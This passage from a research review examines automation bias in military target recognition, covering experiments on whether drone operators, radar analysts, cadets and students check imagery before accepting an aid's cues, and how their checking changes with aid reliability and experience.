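Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, approach the human contribution from another direction. They measure how much of an operator's choice remains unpredictable to someone who knows the aid's verdict. They call this causal responsibility, which is separate from moral or legal responsibility. Their measure uses entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain to happen has an entropy of zero. If *X* is the operator's choice and *Y* is the aid's verdict,

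responsibility = *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*)

where *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about the choice and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is what remains of it once the verdict is known. An operator who always copies the aid scores 0%, and one whose choices have no connection with the aid's verdicts scores 100%.

The scale is far from linear. Suppose an aid classifies half of all objects as targets and half as harmless, and the operator agrees with it 90% of the time in both cases. Knowing the aid's classification reduces the uncertainty about the operator's choice from one bit to 0.47 bits, so the operator's responsibility is 47%. At 99% agreement, responsibility falls to 8%.

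Like the rate of agreement, the score doesn't depend on why the operator disagreed. If this aid is wrong 10% of the time, an operator who corrects every error and one who overrules 10% of the verdicts at random both score 47%. The measure also works only if the record includes objects the aid called harmless. In a file containing only nominations, the verdict is always the same, so it can't help predict the operator's decision. Even an operator who rejected just one nomination in 1,000 would score 100%.

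Douer and Meyer tested whether people contribute as much as they should in a simulated factory inspection. Sixty students judged whether items were defective from the height of a rectangle. Defective items were taller on average, but the heights overlapped. A red or green signal showed an aid's opinion. Half the students saw a large overlap, which limited someone working alone to about 69% accuracy. The other half saw a smaller overlap, with a limit of about 87%. Each student worked with a weak aid that was right on 69% of items and a strong one that was right on 87%, completing 50 practice trials and 50 scored trials with each. The rectangle and the signal appeared together, so looking at the evidence took no extra effort. The experiment therefore measured how much students contributed, not whether they chose to check.

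For each combination, Douer and Meyer calculated the responsibility of someone who made the best use of both sources, and compared it with what the students did:

| Student's own ability | Aid | Responsibility at best use | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (69%) | Weak (69%) | 69% | 77% |
| Weak (69%) | Strong (87%) | 12% | 46% |
| Strong (87%) | Weak (69%) | 87% | 85% |
| Strong (87%) | Strong (87%) | 47% | 60% |

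Most of the measured values are fairly close to the calculated ones. The exception is the weak students with the strong aid, who contributed almost half of the decision when they should have left nearly all of it to the aid. Douer and Meyer attribute this to students overestimating their own ability. The students' performance with the aid corresponds to about 84% correct, but they would have reached 87% by ignoring the rectangle and copying the aid's signal.

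In a second experiment, 30 students did the harder version of the task with the strong aid, and their measured responsibility was 43%, close to the first result. They also used an aid that distinguished defective from intact items equally well but had a much lower alert threshold. It flagged 99.6% of defective items and 65% of intact ones, so its red signals were right only 51% of the time and its green signals 99% of the time. With this aid, calculated responsibility rose from 12% to 73%, and measured responsibility rose from 43% to 85%. A designer who lowers the threshold to avoid misses therefore returns much of the decision to the operator, even if the operator is not very good at the task.

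Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a person in the loop does not guarantee that the person contributes meaningfully, and they propose their measure of responsibility as a way to quantify meaningful human control. The measure would be a poor target by itself, because responsibility can be higher when performance is worse. In the first experiment, the weak students' responsibility was 46% with the strong aid and 77% with the weak one, but their performance corresponded to about 84% correct with the strong aid and 71% with the weak one.

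## Do operators look at the imagery before accepting a target cue?

When the imagery is already on the screen, operators generally look at it, but often not closely enough to notice that a cue is wrong. A cue is anything on the display that directs attention to a possible target, such as a box, an arrow or a colored marker. In several experiments, people with more reliable aids looked less at the imagery or answered faster, and many people followed a wrong cue even though the object was in plain view.

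None of the experiments closest to drone targeting counted how often people accepted a cue without looking at the imagery at all. Some recorded where people looked over a whole mission, and others recorded only answers and response times. In most of these experiments, the imagery was always visible, which makes looking easier than on a system where the operator has to open it.

### Watching feeds from better and worse aids

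In a drone simulation by Lu and Sarter, participants watched six video feeds for targets with the help of onboard automation that was either 95% or 50% reliable. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the less reliable automation more often and spent more time on it. Telling participants how reliable the automation was could also change how they searched. People therefore seem to adjust how much they look according to how reliable the aid is.

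But Rogers and Khasawneh (2019), in *Understanding Reliance and Trust in Decision Aids for UAV Target Identification*, noted that the aid's output and the video shared one area of Lu and Sarter's display, so some of the visits may have been to the aid's cues and not to the video. They therefore gave the aid its own place on the screen. Thirty students flew 20-minute missions in which they tagged red dots in a landscape, either by steering the drones' view with a joystick or by watching for the aid's cues. They also had to answer questions from ground control. The aid detected 90% of the targets for one group and 50% for the other. In missions with four drones, students with the worse aid looked at the drone video for significantly longer.

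This is better evidence that reliability affects how long people look at the imagery, but it doesn't show that they were checking cues. The worse aid erred by missing targets. In a mission with 20 dots, it would leave ten unmarked, compared with two for the better aid. A student who accepted every cue without checking it would still have to search the video for those ten. The researchers had also told one group that its drones had new sensors and the other that its sensors were old or worn out, so the students may have been responding to the description rather than the errors they saw.

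To find out whether operators look before accepting, researchers would need to examine what each operator viewed between the cue and the decision. If an operator accepts 20 cues and looks at the relevant video before deciding on 15 of them, they have accepted 25% without looking. Total viewing time can't be used to calculate this percentage because it includes time spent on other imagery. An operator who looks at each of 20 cues for three seconds has a total of one minute. Another who accepts all 20 immediately and spends ten minutes searching unmarked ground has ten times that total, and would wrongly appear more diligent.

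An operator can look at the imagery at the right moment and still miss the error. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, a review of research on how people read medical scans, describes how Kundel and colleagues used eye tracking to distinguish abnormalities that clinicians never looked at from ones they looked at briefly and passed over.

People don't always look more at a less reliable aid. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Participants spread their attention about equally across the displays and detected the automation's errors about equally well at each level of reliability, though they detected fewer when the workload was high. The researchers concluded that people who monitor several aids tend to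 form one level of trust in the whole system.

Checking every display equally can be a poor use of limited time. Suppose each of the three displays presents 100 events, and they make 30, 15 and 5 errors. An operator who has time to check 100 of the 300 events, and whose checks always reveal the truth, would catch about 17 of the 50 errors by spreading the checks evenly, but 30 by checking only the least reliable display. To do this, the operator must know which display is least reliable, and the difference between 70% and 95% is harder to notice during a busy task than the difference between 50% and 95% in Lu and Sarter's simulation. That may be why the two experiments had different results.

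### Following a cue to the wrong object

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, tested more directly what people do when a cue points to the wrong object. Fifty-six students wore an augmented-reality headset, which displays graphics over the wearer's view of the world. Each sat facing 48 similar objects built from colored toy blocks. On each trial, they studied a picture of one object for five seconds and then looked for it in the room.

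The headset gave three kinds of cue in separate sets of trials. One was a green arrow that pointed to the object wherever the student turned. Another was a small map of the room with a yellow box around the object. The third was an icon, a picture of the target that stayed in view but gave no location. Students also did some trials without a cue.

For half the students, the cue was wrong on 17% of trials. On those trials the target was absent, and the arrow or map directed them to a lookalike that differed in color and shape. They were supposed to select a plain blue block, which meant "not present". The researchers had warned these students that the cues might be wrong, but gave them no feedback on their answers.

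The arrow was the best cue when it was right and among the worst when it was wrong. It saved about ten seconds per search compared with having no cue. With a correct arrow, students chose correctly 89% of the time, but with a wrong one they did so only 13% of the time. The map produced almost the same pattern. With the icon, accuracy was 80% when the cue was right and 43% when it was wrong. (The paper also gives 57% for the latter, but 43% fits its overall figure of 23% correct responses to wrong cues.)

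Students who resisted a wrong cue took much longer than those who followed it:

| Cue | Average time when students resisted the wrong cue | Average time when they followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 41 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Map | 38 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Icon | 52 seconds | 38 seconds |

Warden and colleagues infer from the short times that students blindly followed the cue on most of the trials when it was wrong. This inference fits the arrow and the map better than the icon, because icon users took 38 seconds on average even when they chose wrongly. Some of the extra time with the arrow may have gone into searching the rest of the room for the real target rather than looking longer at the lookalike.

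The students who followed a wrong arrow had looked at the object, because to select anything they had to look directly at it until the headset drew a box around it, and then press a button. But many of them apparently didn't compare it carefully with the picture they had studied. Memory may explain part of this, since the picture had disappeared by then, whereas the icon kept it in view. The objects were also easy to confuse, since students without any cue found the right one only about 65% of the time.

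In 1,000 searches with 170 wrong cues, these accuracies imply that students would be much faster with the arrow and get about 761 right, against 737 with the icon. But they would fail to reject 148 of the wrong cues with the arrow, against 97 with the icon. If speed doesn't matter, the icon is the better choice when an error on a wrong cue is more than about one and a half times as bad as an error on a right one. That would be true for a commander who considers striking the wrong vehicle much worse than losing track of a launcher.

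A drone video with a box around the suspected launcher resembles the arrow more than the icon, because the box shows the location but the operator must compare the object with a launcher from memory. The operator may know well what a launcher looks like, which would make memory less of a problem than it was with the unfamiliar toy blocks. But memory would matter again if the operator had to find one particular vehicle among many similar ones.

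### Wrong verdicts in poor light

A more recent experiment used a setting closer to drone surveillance. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) analyzed data from 17 people who watched a simulated drone flight through a virtual-reality headset. As the drone approached an object on the ground, a marker appeared over the object, red if the aid had classified it as a target and blue if it had not. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong, and they had 2.5 seconds to judge the object themselves. They did half of the blocks in simulated daylight and half in low light.

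In low light, individual accuracy was about 84% overall but only 43.5% when the aid was wrong. The paper's reported accuracies imply that the aid was wrong on about one trial in six. The aid gave a verdict on every trial, so there is no unaided result for comparison. Poor visibility must explain some of the errors, but it can't easily explain all of them, because someone who saw nothing and guessed would be right half the time.

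The researchers also combined participants' answers to simulate teams. Teams of eight that decided by majority vote were right 99% of the time when the aid was right and about 43% of the time when it was wrong. A panel is normally more accurate than one reviewer because its members' errors partly cancel out. But if they all see the same red marker before answering, they may all make the same error, in which case adding reviewers gives little protection.

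These accuracies don't measure how carefully participants examined the objects. The marker was over the object, so they would have seen both at once, and the deadline left little time for a second look. Baker and colleagues also recorded brain activity, and they argue that people who followed a wrong verdict still showed a visual response that distinguished targets from other objects. That would mean they had looked and registered something useful without acting on it, but 17 people is a small sample for that conclusion.

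*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of military identification, had participants identify aircraft in ten scenarios, then gave them a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and let them confirm or revise their answer. Like Holbrook and colleagues' simulated drone strikes, it measures how far people defer to advice, not whether they inspect the picture again.

### More accurate aids, fewer errors noticed

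In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear-weapons laboratory, examined how an aid's accuracy affects how likely people are to notice its errors. They wanted to know how nuclear inspectors might use software that marks objects in pictures. Participants, most of them online workers, searched cloudy grey images for a letter T with a perfectly centered crossbar among similar shapes with off-center crossbars. Simulated software drew boxes around supposed targets, and the researchers set its accuracy at six levels between 50% and 95%.

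Participants could see the image the whole time, and *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, a journal paper on this research, notes that they could verify the boxes if they checked carefully. Without an aid, they were right about 79% of the time. Even an aid that was right only half the time raised their overall accuracy, and better aids raised it further.

At the same time, people with better aids noticed a smaller share of the aid's errors. They also answered faster, which led Gastelum and colleagues to conclude that they were searching less carefully. The researchers found the same decline in a second experiment, in which each aid made only false alarms or only misses. They did not track participants' eyes, so the evidence for less careful searching is the faster answers and the larger share of unnoticed errors. The two together are more convincing than either alone,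 since people might answer faster just because a correct box helps them find the target.

This means that operators may catch a smaller share of errors after an aid is upgraded, even if the remaining errors are no harder to spot than before. That is not a reason to prefer a less accurate aid. An operator who noticed none of the errors of a 95% accurate aid would miss five errors in every 100 decisions. The operator would have to catch 15 of the 20 errors made by an 80% accurate aid, without overruling any correct answers, to do as well.

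The decline seems to conflict with Foroughi and colleagues (2019), who found that detection of errors hardly changed with reliability. This is possibly because their participants watched several aids side by side and judged the system as a whole, while the Sandia participants dealt with one aid's boxes on one image at a time. If so, an analyst who uses several recognition models together may check them all about equally, even when one makes far more errors.

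In a related experiment with airport-style baggage images, people added less to an automated aid's performance as the aid became more reliable. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had 18 graduate students look for weapons and other forbidden items in X-ray images with an aid that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. When the aid gave simple "danger" and "safe" messages, students using the 70% reliable aid were about 70% better at distinguishing dangerous bags from safe ones than the aid alone. The gain fell to 41% with the 80% reliable aid and 11% with the 90% reliable aid. Each group had only six students. The smaller gain also doesn't prove that students looked less at the images, because a more reliable aid leaves fewer errors to correct.

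### Targets that the aid leaves unmarked

People are less likely to notice an aid's misses than its false alarms. In the 2019 experiment by Foroughi and colleagues, participants failed to detect misses about 2.5 times as often as false alarms. The Sandia participants often overlooked more than half of the targets the software had not marked.

Catching a missed target takes more looking than catching a false cue. Participants could check a box in the Sandia images by deciding whether one shape was a T, which was easy if they paid attention, but they had to search the entire image to find an unmarked T. They would have missed some of the unmarked Ts anyway, since people without an aid overlooked 28% of the targets. They probably missed the rest because the absence of a box gave them a reason to stop searching.

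Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, found the same difference with an aid that almost never failed. Seventy-three people monitored three search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two errors, one miss and one false alarm. Of the participants, 34% identified the miss and 67% identified the false alarm.

Each person encountered only one error of each kind, so these percentages measure how many people noticed two particular events, not what share of errors a typical operator would notice over months of work. With 73 participants, the 34% figure also has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Still, it is useful evidence about the situation designers hope to reach, in which errors are so rare that most of an operator's checks find nothing wrong.

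The participants who detected the errors looked at the center sensor feed for longer and moved their gaze to it more often. Those who noticed the false alarm also had a more complex pattern of eye movements in the two minutes centered on it. Part of that period came after the false alarm, so some people may have looked around more because they had already noticed something was wrong. The comparison doesn't show how many more errors people would catch if an instructor told them to look at the feed for longer.

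Participants' trust in the automation fell if they noticed its errors and rose if they did not. To participants who missed both errors, the automation seemed to have worked perfectly for 40 minutes. They had no reason to start checking more, even though they had caught the fewest errors in the group.

An aid may also miss targets for the same reasons that an operator would struggle to see them. *AegisBench* (2026), an audit of software that finds people in drone footage for search and rescue, tested three detectors on two sets of images. In simulated low light, none of them found anyone. The paper points out that an operator can see when a box is in the wrong place, but a frame where the software missed someone looks the same on the display as a correctly searched empty one. This is an argument about the display, not a measurement of operator behavior, but it agrees with the experiments on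 people.

An operator checking a target nomination might look closely at the box around a launcher, correctly decide that it is a launcher, and not notice an unmarked farm worker beside it whose presence should prevent the strike. To detect this problem, researchers would have to record whether operators looked at the area around the marked object, not only how often they inspected the object itself.

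Gastelum and colleagues recommend lowering the alert threshold, because people catch false alarms more easily than misses. That makes sense for nuclear inspection, where a missed facility is the main worry and a colleague can help dismiss a false alarm. The advice is more doubtful for strikes, because a false alarm that nobody catches may lead to an attack on the wrong people.

### When the imagery has to be opened

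Most of these experiments showed participants the object whether or not they meant to check it. An operator who sees a symbol on a map, and must click again to open the video, can accept the recommendation without seeing the object. Schuler's drone task was closer to this situation, and students opened the photographs for many alerts even though doing so lowered their average score. People will therefore sometimes open imagery despite a considerable penalty, at least in a laboratory where they soon learn whether they were right.

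Combining the two kinds of experiment into one estimate of how often operators check would be risky. A student who follows a wrong arrow to a toy block has looked at the object and missed the difference, whereas a participant who accepts an alert with the photographs closed has had no chance to notice anything. Keeping the video on the screen would help the second person but probably do little for the first.

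Small amounts of effort can affect whether operators accept a cue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. That effort was in changing the answer, not in looking at the evidence, but an operator who can accept a cue with one click and must write a justification for every rejection is in a similar position. If the platform also requires a click to open the video, both requirements favor accepting the cue without checking it.

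Some designs hide imagery from operators. In one of Zhou's conditions, the software hid the pictures of bags that it judged safe, and the students checked only those it flagged. Of every 100 bags, 30 contained a forbidden item. The least reliable aid would hide 58 bags, including nine dangerous ones, and the most reliable would hide 66, including three dangerous ones. In interviews, students with the least reliable aid called this unacceptable and said they felt compelled to check every "safe" image when they could. Students with the most reliable aid grew increasingly comfortable with the arrangement, although it would still hide one in ten dangerous bags.

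## Do image analysts and soldiers behave differently from students?

Professionals respond to target aids in some of the same ways as students. Expert radar analysts marked more harmless objects as targets when they had a more reliable aid, and they looked more at vehicles that an aid had marked. In another experiment, however, cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of the same age. None of these experiments measured how often professionals and students checked the same imagery, so they can't show whether professionals check more.

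### Expert analysts with better and worse aids

The most direct evidence on expert analysts comes from Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007), in *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*. They tested 12 Israeli Air Force analysts who specialized in synthetic aperture radar. This type of radar builds a picture from echoes recorded by a plane or satellite. It works over long distances and in any weather, but its images don't resemble photographs and are hard to interpret.

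Each image contained between 10 and 18 objects, and the analysts marked every object they thought was a target. In three sets of 12 images, red rectangles showed what a simulated aid had marked. The researchers told the analysts whether 80%, 50% or 33% of the aid's marks were correct. For comparison, the analysts also worked through a mirror-image version of each set without the aid.

| Share of the aid's marks that were correct | Targets found, with aid | Targets found, without aid | Other objects marked, with aid | Other objects marked, without aid |
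|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% | 58% | 27% | 18% |
| 50% | 69% | 69% | 23% | 24% |
| 33% | 52% | 66% | 21% | 26% |

With the best aid, the analysts found more targets than they did alone, but they also raised more false alarms. With the worst aid, both rates fell. Setter and colleagues concluded that an aid's reliability changed how willing the analysts were to call something a target, but not how well they could tell targets from other objects. The conclusion that their ability didn't change is less certain, because an experiment with 12 people could easily miss a modest change.

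The analysts raised the most false alarms with the best aid, even though a smaller share of its marks were wrong than with the other two. This suggests that they accepted some of its errors, perhaps because they trusted it more and examined its marks less critically.

But the false alarm rate covers all the harmless objects, whether or not the aid had marked them, so there may be another explanation. Suppose a set contains 100 targets and 100 harmless objects, and the aid marks 80 of the targets and 20 of the harmless objects. At the rates in the table, the analysts would mark about 18 harmless objects without the aid and 27 with it. If all the extra false alarms were among the aid's 20 wrong marks, the analysts accepted about 13 of those marks, when they would have chosen three or four of them alone. If the extra false alarms were spread evenly over all 100 harmless objects, the analysts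 accepted only five or six of the wrong marks. In that case, they became more willing to call any object a target, perhaps because a reliable aid led them to expect more targets.

Differences between the sets of images may also explain part of the result. Even without an aid, the analysts marked 18% of the harmless objects in one set as targets and 26% in another. The researchers subtracted these unaided rates to allow for the difficulty of the images, but this also adds any chance variation in the unaided rates to the result. The subtraction raises the difference in false alarm rates between the best and worst aids from about 6 percentage points to about 15.

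Even if the analysts did accept more of the aid's errors, they may have been right to trust it more. A mark with an 80% chance of being correct is good evidence, and someone who uses such marks well will sometimes accept a wrong one. In the example above, the best aid would add about 13 correct targets and 10 false alarms. That is worthwhile for an analyst choosing places for a drone to inspect, but not if each false alarm leads to a strike and a wrong strike is ten times as bad as a missed target.

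The analysts also found fewer targets with the worst aid (52%) than without it (66%), probably because they dismissed some that they would have recognized alone. Telling experts that an aid is unreliable may therefore protect them from its false alarms but make them miss more targets.

### Where expert analysts looked

In a 2008 follow-up, *An Examination of SAR Image Interpretation Aids*, Setter, Marciano and colleagues tracked the eyes of nine expert analysts with a military background. The 2007 experiment had not recorded where the analysts looked. About 80% of the aid's marks were correct, and it marked about 80% of the targets. The researchers had told the analysts to examine every vehicle, whether or not the aid had marked it.

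The analysts examined the marked vehicles more than the unmarked ones, and they never looked at about 6% of the vehicles, or a little under one in an image of 14. They also returned to some vehicles they had already examined and left unmarked. Setter and colleagues inferred that the analysts had lost track of what they had inspected. If so, at least some of the omissions were failures of memory or search rather than decisions to trust the aid.

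In half of the conditions, the analysts could consult a side window with a photograph, a radar image and sketches of each type of vehicle. They used it little, and less as they gained practice. In a larger experiment with 25 analysts, most said they used the window only when unsure about a vehicle, and having it did not significantly change their accuracy. Experts who already know what a tank looks like may have little reason to consult it. The window also contained no new information about the particular vehicle in the image, so ignoring it is different from ignoring a second sensor.

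These results suggest that expert analysts will look at almost every object if the image is already open and their instructions require it. They don't show how often analysts would open an image that was closed. Nine people are also too few to show how common poor habits are. If one analyst in ten routinely accepted marks without looking, a random sample of nine would have a 39% chance of including nobody who did this.

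### False cues in Air Force radar images

Military studies don't always test experts. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) describes a radar-image experiment run for the US Air Force. The 12 participants were volunteers from organizations at an Air Force base. None had operational experience with radar sensors, though nine had taken part in earlier radar-image experiments.

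The participants looked for a Scud missile launcher in 180 real radar images, once with cues and once without. Every image contained the launcher and two other vehicles. The cues were four boxes that an actual detection program drew around the spots it rated most likely to be vehicles. Participants could choose any object, boxed or not.

With or without the boxes, they found the launcher in 79% of the images and took about five and a half seconds. But the boxes raised their average confidence from 4.1 to 4.4 on a six-point scale, so an operator's confidence is a poor guide to whether an aid has helped.

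The average hides large differences between images:

| Boxes | Launcher found | Average time for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No boxes shown | 79% | 5.5 seconds |
| All four boxes wrong | 71% | 8.3 seconds |
| Launcher and one other vehicle boxed | 80% | 5.0 seconds |
| All three vehicles boxed | 88% | 4.2 seconds |

See and colleagues concluded that people do worse with entirely false cues than with no cues at all. This may be true, but they compared results from different sets of images. The 79% without boxes is an average over all 180 images, while the 71% with false boxes covers only the 60 images in which every box was wrong. Images that the program gets wrong may also be harder for people. On open ground, however, participants found the launcher every time when all the boxes were wrong, compared with 95% of the time without boxes. False boxes are unlikely to have helped them,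 so those open-ground images were probably easier than average. The researchers had also shown the same 60 images without boxes, so comparing the two versions would have been a better test.

The longer times suggest that participants kept searching when none of the boxes contained a plausible launcher. In the headset experiment, students who followed a wrong arrow to a toy-block object usually did so quickly. This difference may be due more to the cues than to the people. The arrow pointed to a single lookalike, while the false boxes lay over trees and open ground. Participants also knew that at most one of the four boxes could be right.

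Participants could also press a button to hide the boxes and see the plain image, which is a simple form of checking. The analysis covered accuracy, time and confidence, but not how often people pressed the button.

### Army drone operators

An experiment at a US Army laboratory came closer to real drone work. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) tested 22 qualified Army drone operators with an average of about six years' experience. Each flew a one-hour mission in the Army's own simulator, mainly searching a busy civilian area for a particular target. An aid also alerted them to supposed armored personnel carriers and gave their map locations. The operators controlled the drone's camera and had to confirm or deny that each vehicle was there before the alert disappeared.

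The aid was 90% accurate for 11 operators and 70% accurate for the other 11. The researchers expected the first group to score about one standard deviation higher on the trust questionnaires. The difference was less than 0.2 standard deviations and not statistically significant, so they concluded that the manipulation had not worked.

This result doesn't mean that experienced operators ignore an aid's accuracy. The researchers had planned to test 34 people, but the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted recruitment. With 11 people in each group, the experiment had only about a one in five chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The operators also had only an hour to learn how good the aid was, while doing another task. They came to the laboratory in the evening, after more than 12 hours on duty.

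Some other results pointed in the expected direction. Operators with the better aid agreed more strongly that it analyzed problems consistently and that they would believe it over themselves when unsure. The difference in trust was also largest among the most tired operators. But that analysis divided 22 people into six groups by fatigue and accuracy, an average of fewer than four per group, so the finding is better treated as an idea to test in another experiment.

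The simulator was well suited to measuring checks because operators had to decide whether to point a camera at the place the aid had named. Wilson and colleagues filmed the operators and recorded their key presses and clicks on the aid's suggested targets. However, they reported only their results on trust, which don't show whether operators checked more alerts from the less accurate aid.

### Advice to civilians and cadets

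Two survey experiments had far more participants, but they measured deference, not checking.

Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries across Europe, Asia, North America and Australia. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by features such as tail shape. They practised on five aircraft with feedback, then identified ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The survey described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

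Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts a person's first answer about half the time, so they switched to the advised answer in up to 46% of disagreements. That is lower than the 58% and 67% in the simulated drone strikes described earlier, though the tasks were different.

In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for those with somewhat more, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as people with a little knowledge overestimating how well they understand AI. Few participants scored near the top of the scale, so the 16% is less certain than the other figures. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because half of the advice was right.

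The researchers argued that the public was a suitable sample because they saw no reason why military personnel would perform this task differently. They and Laura Resnick Samotin of West Point later tested that assumption in *What is Human in Judgment?*. They had 236 cadets do the same task in 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

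According to the paper's summary tables, the cadets changed their answer in 14% of rounds with advice, and the civilians in 23%. Elsewhere, the paper gives lower rates of 6.5% and 11.6% without explaining the difference. For the easier rounds, in which all the aircraft's features were at least partly visible, a statistical model that covers only wrong advice found that cadets followed it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%. The paper also reports that cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and civilians in 9.0%, but these percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI was right.

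The paper also reports that the two groups were equally likely to reject correct AI advice, at about 45% of rounds each. This figure probably doesn't measure rejection. If the AI was right in about half of the rounds, 45% of all rounds would mean that people kept their first answer in nine out of ten rounds with correct advice. In many of those rounds, their first answer must already have been right. The comparison is therefore good evidence that cadets resisted wrong advice better, but little evidence of how willing they were to accept good advice.

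Cadets were also more sensitive than civilians to how the survey described the adviser. On the paper's lower count, cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The two rates were almost the same for civilians. The researchers see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. That would be reasonable in real life, where testing should improve an adviser. In this experiment, though, both kinds were equally accurate, so the cadets, like the Israeli radar analysts, were responding to what the researchers had told them.

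### Why might the groups differ?

The simplest explanation for the cadets' resistance is that they were better at the task. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who can see that the tail has the wrong shape has a good reason to refuse advice, while someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking it.

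The groups still differed after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores. But a score out of five is a rough measure of ability, so the model can't fully separate ability from the effects of attending West Point. Someone who guesses will get at least four right 19% of the time, and someone who is right 77% of the time will get three or fewer right about a third of the time.

Self-confidence is hard to separate from ability. In Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country survey, people who identified every practice aircraft correctly later changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, while those who got none right did so more than 25% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn call this an effect of self-confidence because participants knew their practice results. But they did not ask participants how confident they were, and people who are more often right should change their answers less. Confidence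 without ability would be less useful, since an overconfident operator also rejects good advice.

If ability protects people from an aid's errors, professionals should resist those errors best when they can read the imagery well. In the 2007 experiment, expert analysts working alone found only 58% to 69% of the targets, depending on the set of images. On images that difficult, an expert has much the same reason to rely on an aid as a student has on an easier task. An analyst may also be skilled with one kind of sensor and no better than a beginner with another.

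Military training may help too, but the evidence is indirect. The cadets scored higher on knowledge and experience of AI, but in the statistical model this did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The cadets also all attended an American academy and were mostly men, while the civilians came from nine countries and were mostly women. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Testing American university students in the same year as the cadets would have better isolated the effect of training. The cadets were students themselves, so their results can't show how years of military service affect judgment.

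None of these experiments tested the effect of military hierarchy. Each participant decided alone, without a commander waiting for an answer or a unit rule about when to trust the aid. Such rules can matter a great deal. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures of the Patriot missile's automated identification system contributed to three deaths, and they partly blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines Army and Navy air defense incidents, along with cases from aviation and driving, and recommends changing an organization's processes as well as its training and technology. A skilled analyst might resist a wrong recommendation in a laboratory but accept it in a unit that treats the aid's answer as the default. But a commander could make analysts more careful by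 asking what they saw in the imagery before approving a target.

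## Does checking decline as operators gain experience with an aid?

In laboratory experiments, checking often declines, and quickly. In the experiments closest to drone surveillance, students on average checked fewer of the aid's recommendations at the end of a half-hour session than at the start. Some almost stopped checking, while others kept checking nearly everything. When the aid was poor, students who checked less tended to start dismissing its alerts rather than accepting them.

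### One hundred trials with the same aid

Schuler and Yang followed 41 students through 100 trials of the drone task described earlier, in which opening the photographs meant leaving the tracking display. Students saw feedback on their performance after every trial, but nobody told them how accurate the aid was. Over the whole session, 70% of the aid's alerts and 84% of its all-clear reports were correct. Students earned $20 and could win a bonus of $1 to $5.

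The researchers divided the session into quarters of 25 trials:

| Trials | Blind compliance | Blind reliance | Time on tracking display | Tracking score (out of 250) | Detection score (out of 125) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 29% | 44% | 89% | 156 | 102 |
| 26–50 | 42% | 57% | 92% | 182 | 99 |
| 51–75 | 53% | 63% | 94% | 200 | 100 |
| 76–100 | 54% | 65% | 94% | 202 | 99 |

Students became nearly twice as likely to accept an alert without opening the photographs. They couldn't tell which alerts were wrong without looking, so they should have accepted right and wrong alerts unseen at about the same rate. Of every 100 false alarms, they would have accepted about 29 unseen at the start and about 54 at the end.

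The paper doesn't give the share of alerts that students checked, and blind compliance could also rise because people stopped ignoring alerts. But students' time away from the tracking display fell from about 1.1 seconds per trial in the first quarter to 0.6 seconds in the last, which suggests that they did check less.

Because the detection score combines speed with accuracy, it could have stayed steady even if this did harm. Suppose one student accepts every alert immediately. With 70% of alerts correct and five points for a correct report, that student averages 3.5 points per alert. Another student checks every alert, earning three points for reporting a real threat after four seconds and five for correctly leaving a false alarm alone, for an average of 3.6. Their scores are almost equal, even though the first student reports a nonexistent threat after 30% of alerts and the second never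 does. This difference matters far more than the score to an organization that approves strikes.

### All or nothing

An average of 54% could mean that a typical student accepted about half of the alerts unseen, but few students did that. By the last quarter, most either accepted nearly every alert unseen or accepted almost none that way:

| Trials | Accepted over 90% of alerts unseen | Accepted under 10% of alerts unseen | Relied blindly on over 90% of all-clears | Relied blindly on under 10% of all-clears |
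|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 4 students | 19 | 8 | 9 |
| 26–50 | 8 | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| 51–75 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 5 |
| 76–100 | 16 | 15 | 20 | 6 |

The paper's text swaps the final 16 and 15. The rise from 4 to 16 is unlikely to be chance, but the fall from 19 to 15 could be. In the last quarter, the ten students in between accepted roughly 60% of alerts unseen.

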